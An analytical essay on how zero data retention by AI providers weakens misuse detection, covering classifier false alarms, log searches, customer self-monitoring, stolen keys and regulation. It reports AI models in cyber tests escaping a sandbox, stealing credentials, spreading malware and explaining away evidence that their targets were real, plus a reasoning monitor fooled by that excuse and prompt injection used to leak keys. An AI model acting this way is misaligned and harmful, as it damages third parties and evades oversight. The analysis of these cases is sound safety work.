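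For the same reason, child-safety figures from messaging would be a poor guide to how much ZDR weakens misuse detection. If Meta sent fewer reports after it made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, the fall could reflect a change in how the company counts or groups its reports as well as abuse that it no longer sees. Even a fall caused entirely by encryption would mostly measure the loss of image scanning, which AI providers have kept. It would be little help in judging whether providers could detect a spy who asks a model for help with a series of ordinary programming tasks.

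## What is lost when nobody can look back

A provider that stores no text can block a request while it runs, but can't review it later. Providers review old requests to decide whether an alert was right, search for kinds of misuse nobody knew about at the time, improve their classifiers, and tell victims or the authorities what happened.

### Confirming or clearing an alert

Harmful requests are so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its real-time classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct.

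How much these false alarms matter depends on what the provider does next. If it blocks every flagged answer, it stops nearly all the harmful ones and refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, which many customers would put up with. If it bans the account behind every alert, and each alert comes from a different account, it punishes about 105 innocent customers for each guilty one. A provider can therefore block answers on weak evidence, but it needs stronger evidence before it closes an account or calls the police.

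A second stage of review can supply that evidence. Anthropic described one in plans published in October 2024, which remain on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026). A small model that is inexpensive to run would scan text after the request and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. People would review cases that needed judgement.

Anthropic uses a similar process to monitor its own staff's AI agents. The second stage of that process cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to Mowshowitz. In two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. The table applies the factor of 185 to the example, with invented figures for how many true alarms remain.

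| Review | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right | Reviewers needed, at ten minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time check alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 210 |
| Second stage keeps 80% of true alerts | 76 | 54 | 58% | 3 |
| Second stage keeps 40% of true alerts | 38 | 54 | 41% | 2 |

The factor may be different for customer misuse, but even a much smaller one would make an impossible job manageable. People can't read very much. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, for example, researchers go through only about 50 records of agents' work a week.

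Under zero data retention (ZDR), a second model can still do the automated part of this by reading the exchange before the provider deletes it, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. But that model has to work quickly, and a human usually can't review the exchange while a customer waits for an answer. So the provider in the example might end the day with 130 alerts, 54 of them wrong, and no text it could use to identify the wrong ones.

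The provider could count repeat alerts from the same account, but false alarms also repeat. A microbiologist at a vaccine company may trip the same classifier every working day, producing scores that look much like those of an attacker who keeps trying. Somebody who read three of the conversations could probably tell the difference. Without the conversations, the provider has to guess or rely on the customer's explanation.

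Appeals are also harder to decide when the provider has no text from the account. The person deciding has only the score that led to the ban, the account records and whatever the customer chooses to send. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one in 31. In the following six months, it overturned roughly one in nine or ten. Anthropic may have become less careful as the number of bans grew about eightfold between the two periods, or it may have become readier to admit mistakes.

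### Searching old traffic

Two disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 show what a later search of logs can find. One involved Anthropic's own tests and the other its contractors. Neither involved customers with an exemption, so the disclosures don't show what providers have missed because of opt-outs.

#### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In his commentary, Mowshowitz mistakenly describes that figure as the number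 of runs in which Claude actually had access.

In each case, Anthropic had told Claude to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network with no internet connection. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. The records showed what each model then did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
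- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three companies before it published its findings. Neither had noticed the intrusion, which was discovered through Anthropic's records.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude to read. The search found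 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened. If the company had deleted these records after 30 days, as it normally does with customers' text, those covering the break-in and the April incidents would have been gone by then.

Keeping the text also let Anthropic correct its own explanation. In July it wrote that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had been explaining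 away signs that it could do real harm.

Nobody could run that experiment on a classifier score. When an unlogged agent deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's cluster, in the case described earlier, the company could only guess why. The nearest equivalent in customer misuse is reopening a case. A reviewer may accept in June that a firm was testing its own network, then want to reread the conversation in September when another company complains of a break-in.

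#### Contractors without biology classifiers

Contractors had 133 million exchanges over eleven months without biology classifiers. Because no flags were recorded, nobody had a list of suspicious conversations to start from.

According to Anthropic's risk report, as quoted by The Next Web, the company used the transcripts to reconstruct what had happened. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, when about 50,000 people had access. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had peaceful or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

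That is much better than having no idea, but the search could still have missed real misuse. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Asking for help with weapons would have been part of that job. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine attempts, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Sonnet 5 could also have missed some harmful conversations.

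Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also said that finding the gap made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Stored transcripts can help assess a failure only after someone has discovered it.

### Records that nobody reads

Anthropic had evidence of the January break-in for about seven months without knowing it. The company says watching the test logs live would have exposed the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

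Anthropic may have missed the break-ins partly because its monitor read so little of the traffic in which they occurred. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, all the break-ins known at that point happened in a category of internal traffic that the monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If the monitor had sampled whole test runs at random, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of picking at least one of the six runs involved.

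Deleting a bank's unflagged text reduces misuse detection very little if nobody would have searched it anyway. A provider that wants to justify storing everything should be able to say how much of that text its software searches, how often, and for what.

A provider without old records can still act on a newly discovered method of attack. If it learns of the method in March, it can build a classifier and run it on all traffic from then on, including traffic from customers with ZDR. That should find many of the people still using the method. Logs would also let the provider find people who used it in February and then stopped, perhaps because they already had what they wanted, and could help identify their victims. The missing logs therefore matter less for catching a fraudster who uses the method every week than for catching a spy who needed it only once.

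Searching old text is becoming more practical, though. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, which no team of people could have done. Records that would have gone unread a few years ago might now be worth keeping.

### Improving classifiers with real examples

In 2024, Anthropic planned to update its real-time classifiers regularly with what it learned from later monitoring, investigations and outside testers. For example, Anthropic (2025) said in its August 2025 threat report that after finding a criminal who used Claude for data extortion, it built a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical details that could help others recognise it. By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal study of how changing its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It announced the 30-day rule about two months later, but the study is not public, so outsiders can't tell how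 large an improvement the study predicted.

Anthropic ran the transcripts of the test break-ins through several of its safeguards to see which would have stopped the models. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Another set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated.

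Anthropic's earlier tests hadn't prepared it for this, because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When a designer invents examples of attacks, they will mostly contain tricks the designer has thought of.

Still, a provider doesn't need text from every customer to build a good classifier. Anthropic trained the weapons classifiers described earlier on artificial conversations, and it can learn from real misuse by customers who allow storage. Studying a fraud on an ordinary account should help it recognise the same fraud at a bank. The loss is greater for misuse that occurs mainly among exempt customers, such as an intruder using a bank's internal assistant to look for client records.

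Storage also helps a provider measure what its classifiers miss, but reading a random sample by hand works poorly when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, the real-time check misses five harmful requests a day among the nearly 10 million it doesn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about two million requests, on average, to find one. The provider would get more from reading requests that scored just below the threshold, or from having a stronger model reread everything, as Sonnet 5 did with the contractors' messages.

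A provider could do some of this under ZDR by running the stronger model on a sample of requests as they pass through and keeping only the count of disagreements. It would then know roughly how often the two models disagreed, but it would have no examples for checking which model was right or for training the weaker one.

### Giving evidence to victims and authorities

After the test break-ins, Anthropic could tell the affected companies what its models had done to them, and it gave the operators of the software registry details to help them recognise the malicious package. Scores alone wouldn't have shown Anthropic whom to contact. In cases of customer misuse, Anthropic's September threat report says the company shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

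Reports about child abuse depend much less on a general log. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material, and another 13% from a classifier that looks for new material. Both methods can check a file as it arrives, so neither needs a log of past requests. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking, a child in imminent danger or similar matters. These are more likely to depend on what somebody wrote, and some may be the most urgent.

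Outsiders also can't use a stored record if the company that holds it won't release it. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for. He also asked which models and dates the 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three known break-ins were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth later that month. It published one transcript and said it couldn't release others without exposing the affected organisations, but it gave METR wide access to the transcripts. Giving an independent investigator access may be a reasonable compromise, since publishing the full record of a break-in could harm the victim again.

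### What exceptions for flagged text restore

Some of these losses are smaller at a provider that keeps flagged text even under ZDR, as Anthropic may under its older arrangement. In the example of 10 million requests, such a provider could keep all 10,095 flagged requests. Reviewers could confirm or clear each alert, engineers could use the mistakes to improve the classifier, and investigators would have the text of 95 of the 100 harmful requests. OpenAI could keep such text only after placing the customer under Safety Retention.

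The exception reduces confidentiality, because about 99% of the text it preserves is innocent. If the provider kept every flagged request for two years, it would accumulate about 7.4 million, of which only about 69,000 would be harmful. It could avoid storing most of the innocent requests for that long by deleting each one as soon as a reviewer cleared it.

An exception for flagged text does not preserve the five harmful requests a day that the check misses. It may also fail to preserve a spy's 200 ordinary programming questions, since the 95% catch rate in the example applies only to requests that look dangerous on their own. Examples of a newly discovered kind of misuse are likely to be missing from the stored text as well, because nobody had trained the classifiers to flag them.

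In both searches, Anthropic was looking for things its classifiers had not flagged. The test models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses against misuse, and the contractors' setting recorded no flags. If Anthropic had stored only text those classifiers flagged, its investigators would have had almost nothing to read in either case.

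## Whether the customer can take the provider's place

A provider that doesn't store prompts and answers can't review them later, but its customer often can. A bank that sends requests to Claude through its own servers can keep every prompt and answer for as long as its own rules allow, and its staff can read them without an outsider's permission. Exemptions are based on the assumption that approved customers are unlikely to misuse a model and will monitor their own use.

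### Who could misuse an approved account

A provider approves an organisation, but misuse through the organisation's account can come from five sources.

| Source of misuse | Does vetting the firm help? | Could the firm's own review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | Yes, if its business or history gives it away | No, because it would have to report itself |
| An employee | Only if the provider looks at how the firm screens and monitors staff | Often |
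| End users of a product built on the model | Only if the provider looks at how the firm screens its users | Yes, if the firm keeps records and reads them |
| A thief with a stolen key or login | Only if the provider looks at the firm's security | Sometimes |
| An agent acting beyond its instructions | Only if the provider asks what the agent can reach | Often, since it acts in the firm's own systems |

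Vetting works best against dishonest firms. Commercial spyware vendors were among the misusers in Anthropic's September threat report, and a provider that looked into such a company's business might well refuse it an exemption.

A large firm will have some dishonest employees, however respectable it is. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would try to misuse a model in a given year. A bank with 20,000 staff has about an 86% chance of employing at least one such person, and approving the bank as a customer does not change that.

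A provider that approves a firm also relies on the firm to screen its own staff. Anthropic similarly relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors who rated Claude's answers. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the lower tier of chemical and biological attackers Anthropic plans for. A bank probably screens its staff more carefully, but the provider would have to ask how it does so.

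Providers know even less about a product's end users. Geoffrey Mattson, chief executive of the identity-security company SecureAuth, told Willing that Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026 because "we don't actually know who's using a model". The US government had restricted foreign nationals' access, and a login doesn't reliably show a person's nationality. Mattson expects AI providers to adopt "know your customer" checks like those banks use against money laundering. Mattson's company would probably benefit from such checks, but the point about logins is sound. The checks would also have to cover more than the firm that signs the contract, because that firm may not know many of the people using the model either.

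AI agents make responsibility harder to trace because, as Mattson points out, an agent can start other agents, which can start more, and there is no simple standard way to find out who is responsible for the last one. Anthropic's test break-ins also show that an agent can do harm even when nobody at the organisation running it intends any. Vetting the organisation's honesty therefore helps little, though a provider could ask which systems the agent can reach and who can stop it.

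### What thieves have done with customers' access

Anthropic's threat report describes several thefts. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys while breaking into other companies' systems. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity company.

Some thieves found credentials without breaking into anything. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. According to Anthropic, customers also expose keys in public code, websites and chatbots.

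In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, using only stolen keys. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the real owners' requests.

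Another group planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that caused it to reveal the company's keys for several AI providers. The group then tried similar attacks on about 30 other AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Its choice of targets suggests a drawback of trusted-access programmes, because attackers have more reason to steal an account with access to more powerful models.

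Anthropic says a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it for computing at someone else's expense, and hide behind it, because the activity appears to be the owner's. If the owner is a company with a zero data retention (ZDR) exemption, the exemption also covers the thief's requests, so the provider doesn't store their text unless an exception applies.

Anthropic says that in each of these cases the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not its own. It doesn't say in its descriptions of the thefts whether any of the affected customers had ZDR or who first noticed the misuse. The cases show that business accounts get stolen and that the theft can continue for weeks, but not that exemptions made the thefts harder to detect.

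The contractors described earlier, who obtained an API key to Claude Mythos Preview, are a different case. They already worked for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors and used the model outside their assigned work. The biology checks were off because of Anthropic's mistake, not because a customer had opted out. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* probably describes the same incident, since the article also describes access through a vendor. It reports that Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in several of its attempts, a task that would usually take professionals days.

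In December 2024, Microsoft filed a complaint in Virginia alleging that a group it calls Storm-2139 had stolen Azure OpenAI keys from its customers and used them to run an image-making service that got around Microsoft's safety filters. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft did not say in its announcements of the case whether any of the affected customers had modified abuse monitoring.

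### What customers promise, and whether anyone checks

OpenAI holds exempt customers responsible for their users' conduct and expects them to carry out any moderation or reporting the law requires of them. Some of these responsibilities also apply to customers without an exemption. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, for example, requires all developers to ensure their users comply with the law.

In June 2025, Microsoft's application form included a more explicit promise. *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, a post on Microsoft's help forum by a user named Eight (2025), quotes a statement that the customer would "implement systems and measures" to ensure that its use complied with Microsoft's code of conduct. The form also had a checkbox to confirm that the customer understood the risks of turning off abuse monitoring. Eight wanted to apply but didn't know which systems Microsoft expected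 or which risks it meant.

A Microsoft support moderator replied with a demanding list: filters for harmful output, detailed logs of prompts and answers, limits on who could use the service, staff training, and a plan for responding to misuse. The moderator added that ticking the box meant accepting "full responsibility for detecting and managing misuse internally".

This was one moderator's reading, not the text of Microsoft's contract. The moderator wrote that opting out disabled both the automated tools and the human reviewers, which was wrong or is out of date, since automated review can continue according to Microsoft's current documentation. Still, the advice shows that a serious version of the promise would in effect require the company to store its text itself, even though Eight was trying to avoid having that text stored for 30 days.

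Neither OpenAI's description of these duties nor the exchange with Eight mentions anyone checking what the customer has set up. A company could sign Microsoft's statement whether it has a round-the-clock security team or has only sent its staff a list of rules. The provider will detect some failures through its own classifiers and can then restrict the account, but it can't tell from those classifiers whether the customer is looking for the misuse they miss.

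A provider could check more directly without seeing any confidential text. With the customer's agreement, it could send a few harmless test requests designed to trigger an alert, then see whether the customer's staff responded and how quickly.

Customers that offer a product to the public need to know which user sent each request. Anthropic advises them to consider giving each user an ID, requiring people to register, and warning or suspending those who repeatedly break the rules. Sharing the IDs with Anthropic, in scrambled form, is optional. Customers can also limit users to a fixed set of prompts, which leaves less room for misuse.

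Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) give customers more specific work, including setting up storage and having their staff investigate alerts. Help Net Security told security teams at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". FIS, which runs payment and banking systems, plans to send EFS flags straight to its security team. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't set a deadline for customers to answer a flag or explain what happens if they ignore it.

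### What the customer knows that the provider doesn't

Suppose a bank employee asks Claude how criminals split up cash deposits to avoid notice. A reviewer at Anthropic would see a suspicious question. The bank's own reviewer could look up the employee, find that they work on the anti-money-laundering team, and quickly close the case. The bank's reviewer could also find out if the employee instead worked in a branch and had just opened several accounts for the same family.

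The bank can also check whether the employee's laptop was in the office and whether the same login had downloaded client files, and it can ask the employee about it. None of this information appears in the provider's log, even with full retention. A competent customer may therefore be better than the provider at detecting misuse by its own employees.

Companies also told Anthropic that their own reviewers may be allowed to read text that outsiders can't, such as privileged legal material. Customer review is clearly better than having nobody read a flagged conversation.

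But a customer can only review records it has, and an exemption can remove some of the ready-made ones. Anthropic's Compliance API lets companies feed records of Claude use into their own security software. When Anthropic's tools Claude Code and Cowork run on employees' machines, Anthropic stores the session transcripts for six years by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the API doesn't capture these sessions when ZDR applies to them. The API also doesn't provide prompts or answers from the Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own products, according to Anthropic's guide to the API.

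A company with zero data retention (ZDR) can still build its own log. Its web applications can't call Claude directly from the browser, so they have to send requests through the company's own servers, where it can record them. Building the log takes money and effort, and a company that chose ZDR because it wanted no copy to exist may not want a log at all.

Even experienced companies find internal monitoring hard. In August, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all its employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to the security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is (2026). Large banks have monitored their staff for much longer than Anthropic has, but a small software company is unlikely to have done better.

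### Where customer review fails

A customer that is misusing the model won't report itself, and alerts could help it avoid detection. Suppose a company uses Claude to write fraudulent investment offers, and EFS sends it a flag. The company can then change its wording until the flags stop. An unnamed customer praised EFS for giving it "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". EFS gives that control to dishonest firms as well as to the honest banks that should have it. Under PSP, OpenAI also receives a signal, so a dishonest firm can't simply conceal the alert.

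Honest companies also sometimes have reasons not to report misuse. A bank that catches an employee using Claude to plan a theft may dismiss the person and tell nobody outside, to avoid embarrassment. That protects the bank, but the provider doesn't learn the method, and the same method may work on another bank.

The person who receives the alert may be the one who caused it. An administrator who misuses the model could close their own case, unless the customer sends each alert to at least two people in separate departments.

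An attack can also end before a customer's security team can respond. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic reports, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. Suppose a customer's security team works eight hours a day, five days a week, and an attack of that length is equally likely to start at any time. Even if software sent an alert as soon as the attack began, someone would be at work before it ended only about a third of the time. The customer could improve on this by letting its software suspend a key automatically, but that would sometimes cut off legitimate work.

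A thief with full control of the cloud environment could also gain access to the monitoring records, if the customer keeps them there. Attackers think about how victims recover. The hacktivist described earlier, for example, tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. A customer using EFS or PSP would therefore be safer keeping the records in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

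A single customer also can't see misuse that is spread across many customers, as with the hacktivist's rotating keys. If somebody sent 3,000 requests in a month through 30 companies' keys, each company would have to find only about three extra requests a day among its own. The provider would receive all 3,000 and may be the only one able to notice that they belong together.

Customer review is therefore a reasonable substitute for provider monitoring when a large company uses a model internally, records what its staff do and has people on duty at night. It is a much weaker substitute when a small company's product passes on requests from thousands of strangers, because the company may know little more about those users than the provider does and may have far fewer people to investigate them.

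### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must assess and reduce that risk. They must also protect these models against cyberattacks, track serious incidents, and report them to the authorities without undue delay. The article doesn't require providers to store prompts for a particular period or to have people read them.

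A voluntary code of practice, which gives some of the detail behind the rules, lists privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata among the ways a provider could monitor a model after release. This suggests that a system like EFS or PSP could comply. A provider with many exempt customers would still need some way to find out about serious incidents among them.

The Act also sets duties for organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people for jobs or loans. Under Article 26, these organisations must monitor how the system works, tell the provider about serious incidents, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A bank that used Claude to help decide who gets a loan might therefore have to keep some records for much longer than 30 days, even though Anthropic kept none. But most use of a model for programming or writing reports isn't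 high-risk.

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material only once they know about it. It doesn't require them to monitor their users or search for the material, so OpenAI's scanning of images from zero data retention (ZDR) customers goes beyond the reporting duty.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach. As enacted, it requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A developer wouldn't have to report an ordinary fraud, and the law doesn't require it to keep customers' prompts.

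A duty that begins only when a company discovers an incident gives it no direct reason to look harder for one. If an exemption stops a provider from finding an incident, the deadline for reporting it may never start. These laws also don't generally require a bank to tell Anthropic that an employee misused Claude. A contract could require such reports by making the exemption conditional on the customer telling the provider about serious misuse within a few days. The customer would not have to hand over the conversation.
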